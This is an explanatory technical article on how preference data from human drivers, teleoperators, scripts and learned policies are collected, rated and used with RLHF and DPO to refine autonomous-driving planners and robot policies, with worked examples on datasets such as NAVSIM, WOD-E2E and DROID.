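# Preference data from human and machine sources in autonomous driving and robotics

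## How machines learn from demonstrations and comparisons

Preference data are records of choices between alternatives. In autonomous driving and robotics, the alternatives are usually two movements in the same situation, and a judge chooses the better one. Engineers use these choices to adjust a machine that has already learned its basic skill by copying people. Many of the current methods come from work on language models, where people compare two written answers to the same question.

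In the standard account of language-model training, the two answers being compared come from the same model. Data for cars and robots comes from more varied sources: human drivers, teleoperators (people who steer a robot from a distance), hand-written controllers, older and newer versions of a learned system, and people who take over partway through. The mathematics behind the common training methods is tidy when one model produces both answers, and it is not obvious how much of it still holds when the sources are mixed.

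### A car at a crossing

Suppose a car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the curb. The *state* at each instant includes the car's speed and position, the pedestrian's position, and how wet the road is. A driver or a computer chooses an *action*, such as a brake pressure. A *policy* is a rule, learned or human, that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might brake at once with probability 0.7 and coast a little longer with probability 0.3. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions, here from the first sight of the pedestrian until the car stops, and a *segment* is a piece of a trajectory.

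A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a human driver or an expert controller produces as an example to copy. A *rollout* is a trajectory that engineers get by running or sampling a learned policy. The policy that produced a trajectory is its *behavior policy*, which is the driver or controller for a demonstration and the learned policy for a rollout.

The *reference policy* is the fixed policy from which preference training starts, and the training penalizes departures from it. In driving, it is usually a policy that engineers trained to copy human drivers, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers refine driving models after that initial stage.

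### Copying a driver

Imitation learning needs a dataset of observations $o_i$, each with the expert's response $y_i$, which may be an action or a future path. Training searches for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average error smallest:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is often a distance between the predicted path and the expert's path.

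Suppose the human driver stops 2 meters short of the crossing. One learned policy stops 5 meters short, and another stops 1 meter inside the crossing. Both miss the human's stopping point by 3 meters, so they have the same squared error, but the first may annoy the driver behind and the second may hit the pedestrian. A demonstration shows a good action but doesn't indicate which departures from it are serious. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this asymmetry for emergency braking. A plan that overshoots the human's path can end in a collision with the vehicle ahead, while a plan that lags behind it tends to be safe, yet mean squared error penalizes the two equally.

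Copying has another weakness, which appears only when the network drives. The network trains on states that the expert visited, but on the road its own small errors put it in slightly different states, where it makes more errors. In the driving survey's example, a minor drift from the lane center grows until the car leaves the drivable area. The survey adds that the training data contains few recoveries from such drifts.

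Comparisons can supply some of the information that the squared error leaves out, as when a rater marks the stop 5 meters short as better than the stop inside the crossing. Imitation is still useful, though. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) generated comparisons between candidate paths. Training on those comparisons alone improved a score based on human ratings but increased the distance to the human path. Imitating the path that human raters liked best improved both measures, and it raised the rating score more than the comparisons did. The best model used both imitation and comparisons.

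### From two scores to a probability

Raters are inconsistent. Show the same two stops to a hundred people and some will pick the one that most reject. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every trajectory has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of preferring trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ in situation $x$ is

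$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Give an early, gentle stop a score of 1.2 and a late, hard stop a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 judgments in 100 should favor the early stop. With equal scores the probability is one half, and with a difference of 3 it is about 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. (Some methods for robots compare segments by regret, their shortfall against the best available choice, instead of by a plain score.)

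### Two routes to a policy

The older route from comparisons to a policy has two stages, and people usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers first fit a *reward model* $r_\phi$, a network that assigns a score to a trajectory. With $\tau_w$ for the preferred trajectory of a pair and $\tau_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,\tau_w) - r_\phi(x,\tau_l)\big)$$

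If the rater chose the early stop in the example above, the network's scores of 1.2 for that stop and 0.2 for the other give a loss of 0.31. Swapping the two scores would raise the loss to 1.31.

Next, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that its own rollouts earn high scores, minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,\tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

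The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over trajectories from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only near its training data. Without the penalty, the car could learn an odd braking pattern that no rater ever saw but that happens to get a high score.

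Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for language models, removes the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

$$\pi_r(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,\tau)}{\beta}\Big)$$

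This holds because the objective equals, up to a constant, $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between the candidate policy and $\pi_r$, and that divergence is smallest when the two coincide. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible trajectory, which makes it too expensive to compute in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

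Both trajectories of a pair start from the same situation $x$, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only their difference. The awkward term cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown best policy leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

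Each training step raises the probability of the preferred trajectory and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the current policy still ranks incorrectly relative to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

RLHF and DPO also differ in where their training trajectories come from. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that RLHF generates new outputs during training, while standard DPO uses a fixed dataset. By their count, RLHF holds four models in memory and DPO holds two, which explains much of DPO's appeal. They also rate DPO as weaker than RLHF on inputs unlike its training data. A policy that makes no rollouts during training gets no feedback on its own new mistakes.

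The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. At the optimum, the odds of the early stop against the late stop are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the early stop's reward minus the late stop's. If the reference policy makes the late stop twice as often as the early one, and the early stop scores one point higher, the optimal odds are $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/\beta}$.

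| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Odds, early stop to late stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.82 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | about 11,000 to 1 |

Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing text.

With $\beta = 2$ the car still brakes late more often than early, even though raters favor the early stop. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use cases like this one to argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best policy under the penalty makes the preferred item more likely than the alternative. This condition fails when the reference policy favors the alternative too strongly. The derivation above does not seem to need the condition, and they grant that RLHF also leaves the worse item more likely in these cases. Their practical warning is still sound, because DPO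 measures improvement over the reference policy, so the loss can fall while the car still usually brakes late.

### Where the pairs come from

In the standard method, the reference model generates two answers to each question, people mark the better one, and DPO trains on their choices. The same model is therefore both the behavior policy for the two answers and the reference policy. In driving, the equivalent would be to sample two approaches to a crossing from the current planner and ask a rater to choose the better one.

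Rafailov and colleagues did not follow this recipe exactly in their own experiments. Their sentiment experiment came closest, since the reference model wrote both texts in each pair, but a sentiment classifier rather than a person marked the better one. For summarization, they used human judgments on the output of a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, the answers came from an unknown language model, so they trained a substitute reference model on the preferred answers, which they say reduces the mismatch. DPO still worked, and its summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 57% for RLHF. This gives some reassurance about small mismatches, but it is weaker evidence about a human driver and a neural planner, which differ far more than two similarly trained language models do.

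The loss can also be computed on pairs from other sources, because it uses the probability of each trajectory under $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and doesn't include the behavior policy. A planner can assign a probability to a human's stop as well as to its own. The origin of the pairs does affect how to interpret the result. People usually take the trained policy to be the one that maximizes the raters' hidden reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from the reference. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and some chance of comparison for every trajectory, this interpretation is correct however engineers draw the pairs, though Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, stress that this invariance depends on the Bradley-Terry model.

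Real datasets are finite, so their labels cover only the behaviors sampled for comparison. Suppose the planner habitually brakes late, and the dataset compares only human stops, one 2 meters short of the crossing and the other 4 meters short. DPO can still train on those pairs, but the labels concern stops that the planner rarely makes and contain nothing direct about its late braking. Training on them may partly correct the late braking through the shared network, but no comparison directly penalizes it.

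In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were early to observe that the preference formula does not depend on the distribution of the two answers, but the estimate of the best policy does. They also note that real preference data come from "mixed unknown policies", including earlier models and other agents. In their view, proper estimation requires pairs from the best policy, which nobody has, so they approximate it with a reward model and filtered samples. This requirement is stricter than necessary for a correctly specified model, which can learn from any pairs with good coverage, but it is a sensible direction for a network with limited data.

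Some driving work follows the standard method closely. Shang and colleagues sample candidate paths from the current planner and prefer the one with the best combined score for safety and similarity to the human path. The rejected path is an unsafe candidate close to the human path or the preferred one. Both paths come from the same behavior policy, so they form a *same-source pair*. The planner scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planned paths on recorded scenes, 1.9 points above the best earlier imitation method. This gain reflects a new pretraining target as well as the DPO stage, so it does not isolate the benefit of sampling from the planner.

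A pair that compares a human's stop with a planner's stop is a *cross-source pair*. In a set of such pairs, the preferred stops may be mostly human. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO shifts probability toward whatever is more common among preferred trajectories than among rejected ones.

### Who acted and who judged

The word "human" covers two roles here, and it is easy to run them together. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) writes the probability of a data point as a product, which in driving terms is

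$$\mu(x)\;\pi(\tau_1 \mid x)\;\pi(\tau_2 \mid x)\;p^*(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid x)$$

Here $\mu$ gives the situations, $\pi$ the trajectories, and $p^*$ the judgment. Mixed behavior policies change the factors $\pi$. For example, fifty drivers and three versions of a planner may supply the trajectories while a single safety engineer judges them all, and the Bradley-Terry model could still describe her choices perfectly. If one planner supplies every trajectory but hundreds of raters with different tastes compare them, the mix of judges changes $p^*$.

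*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) formalizes the problem of mixed judges by assuming that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal scores, which can vary freely from person to person. The pooled answers then need not fit any single set of scores. For example, raters might compare stops 6, 4 and 2 meters short of a crossing. Half are cautious and add three points for each extra 2 meters of margin, while the other half are impatient and subtract one point for the same distance. Pooled, 61% prefer 6 meters to 4, and 61% prefer 4 to 2. A single set of scores that fits those two results predicts that 71% will prefer 6 meters to 2, but only 56% do.

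Recording who judged each stop would help correct that error, but recording which policy drove the car would not, since one planner made all three stops. A dataset may mix the roles of driving and judging, and sometimes one person fills both. By grabbing the wheel at the crossing, a safety driver judges what the planner was doing and also produces the rest of the trajectory.

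## How driving data are collected and rated

A driving trajectory can come from a human driver, the car's software, a model that generates possible paths for a recorded scene, or a planner running in a simulator. The source determines how much researchers can later learn about the behavior policy that produced the trajectory. Engineers who keep a copy of their planner can rerun it and compute the probability of each path. Outsiders using a public driving log often can't tell whether a person or a computer was steering.

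### Logs from the road

The clearest example of human driving data is nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) report that they told the operators to drive naturally and safely along known routes, such as those between Las Vegas hotels. They left out night and heavy rain because these conditions would have harmed the automatic labeling. They chose manual driving because, they write, most other datasets mix manual and automated driving, and a planner trained on the mix may pick up less desirable habits. The operators presumably had habits of their own, so the data don't represent a single human driving policy.

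*NAVSIM* (2024), the benchmark on which Shang and colleagues tested their planner, reuses a selection of these drives. It starts from 120 hours of nuPlan logs and applies two filters. The first removes easy scenes, in which a car does well just by holding its speed and heading. Before filtering, a car that did this scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human driver. The second removes scenes in which the human's own path scores below 0.8 on the benchmark's combined measure of safety, progress and comfort. The version of the filtered data used in *MORE* (2026) has 103,288 training samples and 12,146 test samples.

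*Driving on Registers* (2026) lists the human driver at 94.8 on the NAVSIM test scenes and its own planner at 94.6 after extra training on simulated data. The human score would probably be lower if NAVSIM had kept the scenes in which people scored badly. Anyone who builds preference pairs from NAVSIM therefore takes the human paths from scenes already filtered by the benchmark's own scoring.

Logs of self-driving cars are harder to interpret when a trained operator sits in the driver's seat, because the operator can take over at any time. A "self-driving" trip may then have two behavior policies, one before the takeover and one after it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) separates these trips from those with nobody available to take over. Around Phoenix, cars with an operator drove 6.1 million miles in 2019, and cars without one drove 65,000 miles between January 2019 and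 September 2020.

Waymo's *FAQ* describes its Open Dataset as an "unlabeled mixture" of manual and autonomous driving, and says that users cannot tell the two apart. The dataset's motion data contain 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, or 574 hours, which the company mined for interesting interactions such as merges and unprotected turns, according to Waymo's *About* page. The data do identify which vehicle in a scene is Waymo's, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), so a researcher can separate it from the surrounding traffic. The same study notes that Waymo's processing smooths the recorded positions, which may erase some of the small differences in style that could have distinguished manual from autonomous driving.

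Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PAVE*, took the opposite approach and labeled every frame as human or autonomous. They recorded 140 hours of driving in five production car models, including a Tesla and an XPeng. Their abstract describes the data as entirely autonomous, but the dataset description includes both modes. The label doesn't identify the driving policy, since "autonomous" covers software from several manufacturers, including systems that need a person to watch the road. That is still more detail than most datasets include. Their comparison lists nuScenes and all of the Waymo datasets as mixed and unlabeled.

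### Paths over a recorded scene and runs in a simulator

A driving log records only what happened in each scene, so to compare alternatives, engineers need paths that nobody drove. The easiest method is to give a model the sensor data from one instant, let it propose a path, and then estimate what would have followed.

*BLUE* (2026) describes how NAVSIM simulates driving. The model sees the initial scene and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simple controller then steers a simulated car along the path, while every other road user repeats its recorded movements. The model does not replan during those four seconds. Engineers know the behavior policy exactly, provided they record which version of the model produced each path. The weak point is that the traffic does not react. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind continues as recorded.

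Simulators run the planner repeatedly during a drive, so its small errors can accumulate as they would on the road. In nuPlan's simulator, a run lasts 15 seconds and the planner makes a new plan ten times a second (*CarPlanner*, 2025). The other vehicles either replay the log or react using a simple car-following rule. Karnchanachari and colleagues say the reactive version reduces false collisions, but pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log because their behavior is hard to model. HUGSIM, a newer simulator that *MORE* uses, also redraws the camera images as the car moves. In all of these systems, the simulated car's behavior policy is known, but the policies of the traffic around it are partly invented.

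| Data | Size | Who controlled the car | Public record of the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan logs | 1,282 hours | Human operators | All manual |
| NAVSIM | 103,288 training and 12,146 test samples | Human operators in the log; the tested model for new paths | All logs manual |
| Waymo motion data | 103,354 segments, 574 hours | People and software | None |
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 hours | People and software, according to Li and colleagues | None |
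| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments | People and software | None |
| PAVE | 140 hours | People and the software of five car models | Label on every frame |
| nuPlan simulator | Runs of 15 seconds | The planner under test | Known to whoever runs it |

### From six million miles to one frame

Most of these datasets contain no judgments about which path is better. The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, or WOD-E2E, does, and its makers have described the labeling in unusual detail. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, collected 4,021 segments of 20 seconds from "a mixture of autonomous and manual driving". (Segments of that length would add up to about 22 hours. They give a total of approximately 12, so they may be counting only part of each one.)

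The segments show rare events, such as a flock of birds on the road or a rider falling from a scooter. To find them, Waymo ran automatic rules and a multimodal language model over its driving logs. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, this search kept 6,888, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept 30% of them, leaving about 0.03% of the original miles. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as less than 0.003%, but the mileage figures support the paper's number. The dataset is explicitly meant to concentrate on rare events, so its scores don't measure ordinary driving.

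Labelers then choose a *critical frame*, where the comparison will begin. They watch the whole video, decide what the car ought to do, and look for the earliest frame in which the event is visible. The car must also have "already started taking action" in the chosen frame, for instance by starting to brake. Xu and colleagues require this to avoid a "reaction bias" from the car's earlier motion, which every model receives as an input. They don't elaborate, but a history of steady cruising would presumably make a model more likely to keep cruising.

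The rule also lets the original driver influence the comparison. If a pedestrian comes into view at second 5 of a recording, an attentive driver might brake at 5.5 seconds and a slow one at 7. In the slow driver's recording, the critical frame comes later, when the car is closer to the pedestrian and still at full speed, and every path that raters compare starts from there. If the driver never reacts, no frame fits the instruction. The ratings therefore provide much more information about how to continue a reaction than about whether to begin one. Reaction time is one of the grading criteria, but part of the delay may have passed before the comparison starts.

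### Three paths and their scores

The paths that raters see come from an existing prediction model rather than the log. The model generates up to 64 possible continuations from the critical frame. Xu and colleagues name Wayformer, a network that forecasts the movements of road users, as an example. Software sorts the paths into buckets by speed, acceleration and lane changes. It then draws a small set from the buckets, usually fewer than 12, and typically takes the leftmost, middle and rightmost paths.

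This procedure changes how often each behavior appears. If 60 of the 64 paths stay in the lane and 4 swerve left, a swerve can still easily make the short list. Having the prediction model is therefore not enough to calculate the probability that a path reached a rater, which also depends on the buckets and the rater's own choice.

A rater picks three paths from the short list. At least one must be good driving, and the other two should show different behavior that may be worse. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. A path that reacts late, breaks a traffic rule and brakes too hard gets $10-2-2-1=5$. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. They need this discretion because a path with one fault in each of the five categories would otherwise still have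 2 points. Under a literal reading of the rubric, a path whose only fault is a collision gets 8 points, the same as a path with two minor faults. Raters probably don't apply it that way, but the rubric allows it.

Xu and colleagues describe the spread of quality as a "deliberate separation". The best path in a scene never scores below 6, their minimum for safe and feasible driving, but many third-ranked paths do. Yang and colleagues give a good argument for this separation in their driving survey, where they warn that training on pairs may bring little improvement when the two paths show no meaningful trade-off. The drawback is that the contrasts reflect what raters found instructive, so few comparisons may resemble the choices of a planner that usually chooses between two decent paths.

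Xu and colleagues present the prediction model's 64 samples as a source of diversity and do not treat the model's limits as a deliberate choice. But if the right response to a falling scooter is to brake harder than in any of the samples, no rater can reward it. They guarantee that every scene has an acceptable path but do not explain what happens when the model generates none. Such scenes may be excluded, and they would be the ones in which the model's predictions were worst.

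The recorded traffic also affects the scores. Raters watch each candidate path among road users who repeat their logged movements. A pedestrian who stepped back because the real car kept coming will step back from every candidate, including one that stops in good time. The original driver's behavior therefore influences the judgments even when that driver's path is not among the candidates.

Xu and colleagues report that a model generated the three reference paths and people selected and scored them, although one passage calls the paths "generated by human raters". This matters for building preference pairs, because if a single prediction model made all the candidates in a scene, any two of them form a same-source pair, whatever mixture of drivers produced the underlying log. Waymo has released ratings only for the 479 validation segments. With three paths in each, this gives 1,437 rated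 paths and at most 1,437 pairs, fewer if there are ties. That is little data for training, and *VL-DPO* used machine-generated comparisons instead.

### The Rater Feedback Score

A new planner will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated paths. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) extends the ratings to nearby paths. It checks the planner's position 3 seconds and 5 seconds after the critical frame. Around each rated path, at each of those times, there is a rectangular *trust region*. Inside it the planner gets the rater's full score $s_i$ for path $i$. Outside it the score falls by a factor of ten for each further threshold of distance:

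$$s_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } d_i(t) \le 1 \\ s_i \times 0.1^{\,d_i(t)-1} & \text{if } d_i(t) > 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $d_i(t)$ is the planner's distance from rated path $i$, counted in thresholds. There is one threshold along the direction of travel and another across it, and $d_i(t)$ is the larger of the two resulting numbers. In the paper's version, the planner takes the best of the three scores at each time. The RFS is the average over the two times, with a minimum of 4:

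$$\mathrm{RFS} = \max\left\{4,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\max_i s_i(3) + \max_i s_i(5)\Big)\right\}$$

The full thresholds are 4 meters along the direction of travel and 1 meter across it at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 meters at 5 seconds. For slower cars, they are multiplied by a factor that rises linearly from 0.5 at 1.4 meters per second to 1 at 11 meters per second.

For example, a car approaches a crossing at 6.2 meters per second. This speed is halfway between 1.4 and 11, so the factor is 0.75 and the thresholds along the road are 3 and 5.4 meters. A rater gave 10 to an early stop and 6 to a late one, with deductions for reaction time and legality. The planner's path lies between the two stops and has no sideways error. The third path, a swerve, is too far from the planner's path to matter.

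| Time | Distance from the early stop | Its score | Distance from the late stop | Its score | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.6 m | $10 \times 0.1^{0.2} = 6.3$ | 1.5 m | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 5 s | 4.0 m | 10 | 7.0 m | $6 \times 0.1^{0.3} = 3.0$ | 10 |

The RFS is $(6.3+10)/2$, or about 8.2. Waymo's challenge page describes a slightly different rule that uses the score of the closest rated path instead of the best available score. Under that rule, the planner gets 6 at the first check and 8.0 overall.

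The two rules can differ far more than that. The two stops in the earlier example, 2 meters short of a crossing and 1 meter inside it, are 3 meters apart, so at this speed each lies within the other's trust region. If raters give the first stop a 10 and the second a 4, a planner that stops 1 meter inside the crossing gets 10 under the paper's rule and 4 under the website's. If they rate only the first stop, the planner gets 10 under both. Waymo says it widened the thresholds along the road to allow for uncertainty about depth in camera images, which is reasonable, but stopping a few meters too late can injure someone.

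Because the minimum score is 4, some bad paths get the same score even though one is worse than another. In the paper's version, a planner gets 4 whether it matches a path rated 2 or turns right where every rated path turns left. A good maneuver that the prediction model never proposed may also get 4. Xu and colleagues show a planner that drives fast through the unrated space between a lane-keeping path and a lane change. It gets 4 because it is far from every rated path, though no rater has judged the path it took.

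### Distance from a path and human ratings

The usual alternative is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between a predicted path and a single reference path. Xu and colleagues plotted ADE against RFS for 19 submissions to their public leaderboard and found only a mild correlation. For example, WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs, 2.8, but a much lower RFS than most, while HMVLM had a higher ADE than many and an RFS near the top.

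This is good evidence that the two measures rank planners differently, but weaker evidence that copying the logged driver fails to please raters. On the leaderboard, ADE is the distance to the highest-rated path, not the logged path. If the plot uses the same definition, both axes depend on the raters' choices. Some of the disagreement also follows from the formulas, since RFS ignores errors inside a trust region and accepts any of three paths. The six methods Xu and colleagues discuss in detail score within a narrow range, 7.54 to 7.99, which makes any correlation look weaker.

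RFS was also tested on a model as it was given changes expected to improve it: training on rare scenes, more cameras and several samples per prediction. The score went from 7.14 to 7.39. It rose with each change, as expected, but by less than 0.1 each time, and the paper gives no margins of error.

The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), reports a better test. The researchers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while the surrounding traffic reacted to it, then compared the paths on measures such as collisions, progress and staying on the road. RFS picked the same best path as these measures 82% of the time, against 51% for ADE. This makes it less likely that the ratings are a product of replayed traffic. But the comparison relies on fixed rules, and the same supplement argues that such rules wrongly punish a car for leaving the road to avoid a crash. Agreement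 with these rules is least informative in the strange scenes for which Waymo built the dataset.

### The missing driver label

No public description of WOD-E2E mentions a record of who was driving in each segment. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page lists camera images, a route command, the car's motion and the rater scores. Li and colleagues classify the dataset as mixed and unlabeled, which fits Waymo's general statement about its Open Dataset. Waymo may well have this information, but outside researchers can't use it.

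The gap affects the 2,037 training segments most. They have no ratings, so a planner would naturally be trained to copy the recorded future, which in some segments was produced by Waymo's software. Researchers can't give the human-driven segments more weight or check whether they differ from the others. The mining may also have made some situations more common with one type of driver. One criterion selects scenes in which pedestrians make unsafe moves "specific to the autonomous vehicle". If most of those scenes come from cars that were driving themselves, a planner that imitates the log will learn how to handle such pedestrians mainly from Waymo's software.

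## How robot data are collected and compared

Some robot datasets, unlike the public Waymo data, identify the person who produced each trajectory. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes 76,000 successful attempts at everyday tasks with one model of robot arm. Fifty people at 13 institutions steered the arms, and every trajectory includes an ID for the person who steered.

### Steering a robot by hand

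A DROID operator holds a virtual-reality controller, and the robot's gripper follows the operator's hand. Software logs the commands 15 times a second, along with images from two cameras on tripods and one on the robot's wrist. The trajectories total 350 hours and last about 17 seconds, or 250 steps, on average.

Khazatsky and colleagues tried to limit the operators' influence on the mix of tasks. An operator takes the robot to a new place, such as a kitchen, positions the cameras and lists the tasks that the scene allows. Software picks a task from the list at random before each attempt, since operators might otherwise favor easy tasks or nearby objects. Operators still choose the scene, write the list and judge whether their own attempts succeeded. They marked roughly 16,000 further attempts as failures, about 17% of the total. The public release includes these failures, though they are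 not counted in the figure of 76,000.

The controls used to collect demonstrations depend on the robot. For a large test of robot policies, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, using a different interface for each of four robots. Operators of the small SO-101 arm move a second arm by hand, and the robot copies it. Operators of the humanoid wear a headset while ready-made software controls the robot's whole body. The humanoid's behavior policy therefore combines a person's input with software, even though these trajectories count as human demonstrations.

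### Scripts, learned policies and pooled data

A scripted controller follows fixed instructions, such as lowering the gripper onto an object and closing it. Learned policies can also collect data without an operator. Engineers who keep everything a policy does during training get clumsy early attempts and more skilled later ones from versions of the same network. The table shows how much the mixture varies. Its figures for the older datasets come from a comparison by Khazatsky and colleagues.

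| Dataset | Trajectories | Who or what controlled the robot |
|---|---|---|
| RoboNet | 162,000 | Scripts |
| MT-Opt | 800,000 | Scripts and learned policies |
| RoboSet | 98,500 | 30% people, 70% scripts |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,100 | 85% people, 15% scripts |
| DROID | 76,000, plus about 16,000 failures | People |
| Open X-Embodiment | Over 1 million | A mixture, from 60 datasets |

The largest pool in the table, *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), combines 60 datasets from 34 laboratories and covers 22 types of robot, from single arms to four-legged machines. Policies trained on data from several robots could outperform policies trained only on data from the robot under test.

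To train one network on all of this, they chose one camera view per dataset and converted every action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. They scaled the numbers separately for each dataset but did not align the coordinate frames. They also kept each laboratory's convention for whether the numbers represent absolute positions, relative positions or velocities. The same seven numbers may therefore move one arm to a certain point and another at a certain speed.

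A rater who watches two videos sees only the motions, so the convention doesn't affect the judgment. A network trained on the numbers has to infer the convention, probably from the camera image. Training can therefore encourage it to recognize the source of a trajectory, even without a policy label.

### Traces of the source

Camera position is probably the easiest clue to which dataset a trajectory came from. O'Neill and colleagues note that the views still differ substantially between datasets after their processing. Within DROID, operators move the cameras often, but one person typically records up to 100 trajectories in a scene before moving on. The background may therefore identify the operator nearly as well as an ID would.

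The control rate affects the size of each step. At the same speed, an arm that receives 5 commands a second moves three times as far per command as one that receives 15. The rate also changes how much time a segment covers. A segment of 100 steps lasts 6.7 seconds at 15 commands a second, while at 5 commands a second it lasts 20 seconds, which may be long enough to finish a task.

The length of a recording can also reveal whether a policy or a human teleoperator controlled the robot. *RoboArena* (2025), by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, describes a network of seven universities that tests robot policies. Evaluators stop a rollout when the robot completes the task or reaches a time limit, so failed rollouts will often have the same maximum length, while a teleoperator can give up at any moment.

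Differences in speed, pauses and smoothness are harder to predict. A teleoperator may pause to judge a distance and then jerk the arm back after a miss. A script would tend to repeat the same speeds on every attempt. A learned policy could resemble either, since a network that copies people may copy their hesitation.

Raters respond to some of these traces. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it "acted more swiftly or confidently". So speed is a legitimate reason to prefer a rollout, as well as a clue to which policy produced it. If all the fast rollouts come from one policy, the labels can't show whether raters like speed or something else about that policy.

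### Two segments drawn at random

Researchers often build comparisons from a fixed pool of trajectories collected for other purposes. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) state in *Beyond Reward* that such a pool may contain trajectories from poor or even random behavior policies. The usual test bed is D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks with recorded data. Its "medium-replay" sets contain the data recorded while a policy trained to a medium level of skill, so they mix many versions of that policy. Its "medium-expert" sets combine data from a medium policy and an expert one.

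An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, used human labels on these sets. Each comparison shows two segments of 100 steps. They used 100 comparisons per set, or 500 for medium-replay sets. The exception was the medium-replay set for a walking robot, which they cut back to 100 comparisons because that was enough. For several tasks they reused labels from Kim and colleagues, who don't specify in their paper how they chose the segments. For the rest, An and colleagues drew two trajectories at random and then one random segment from each.

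Picking a trajectory at random and then a segment from it gives a short trajectory the same chance as a long one. Suppose a pool contains one trajectory of 1,000 steps, in which the robot stays upright, and five of 200 steps, each of which ends in a fall. With this method, 83% of segments come from the short trajectories. Drawing uniformly from all possible 100-step segments lowers that to 36%, because the long trajectory has 901 possible starting points and the short ones have 101 each. Two teams could therefore both accurately report using "random segments" but show their raters very different behavior.

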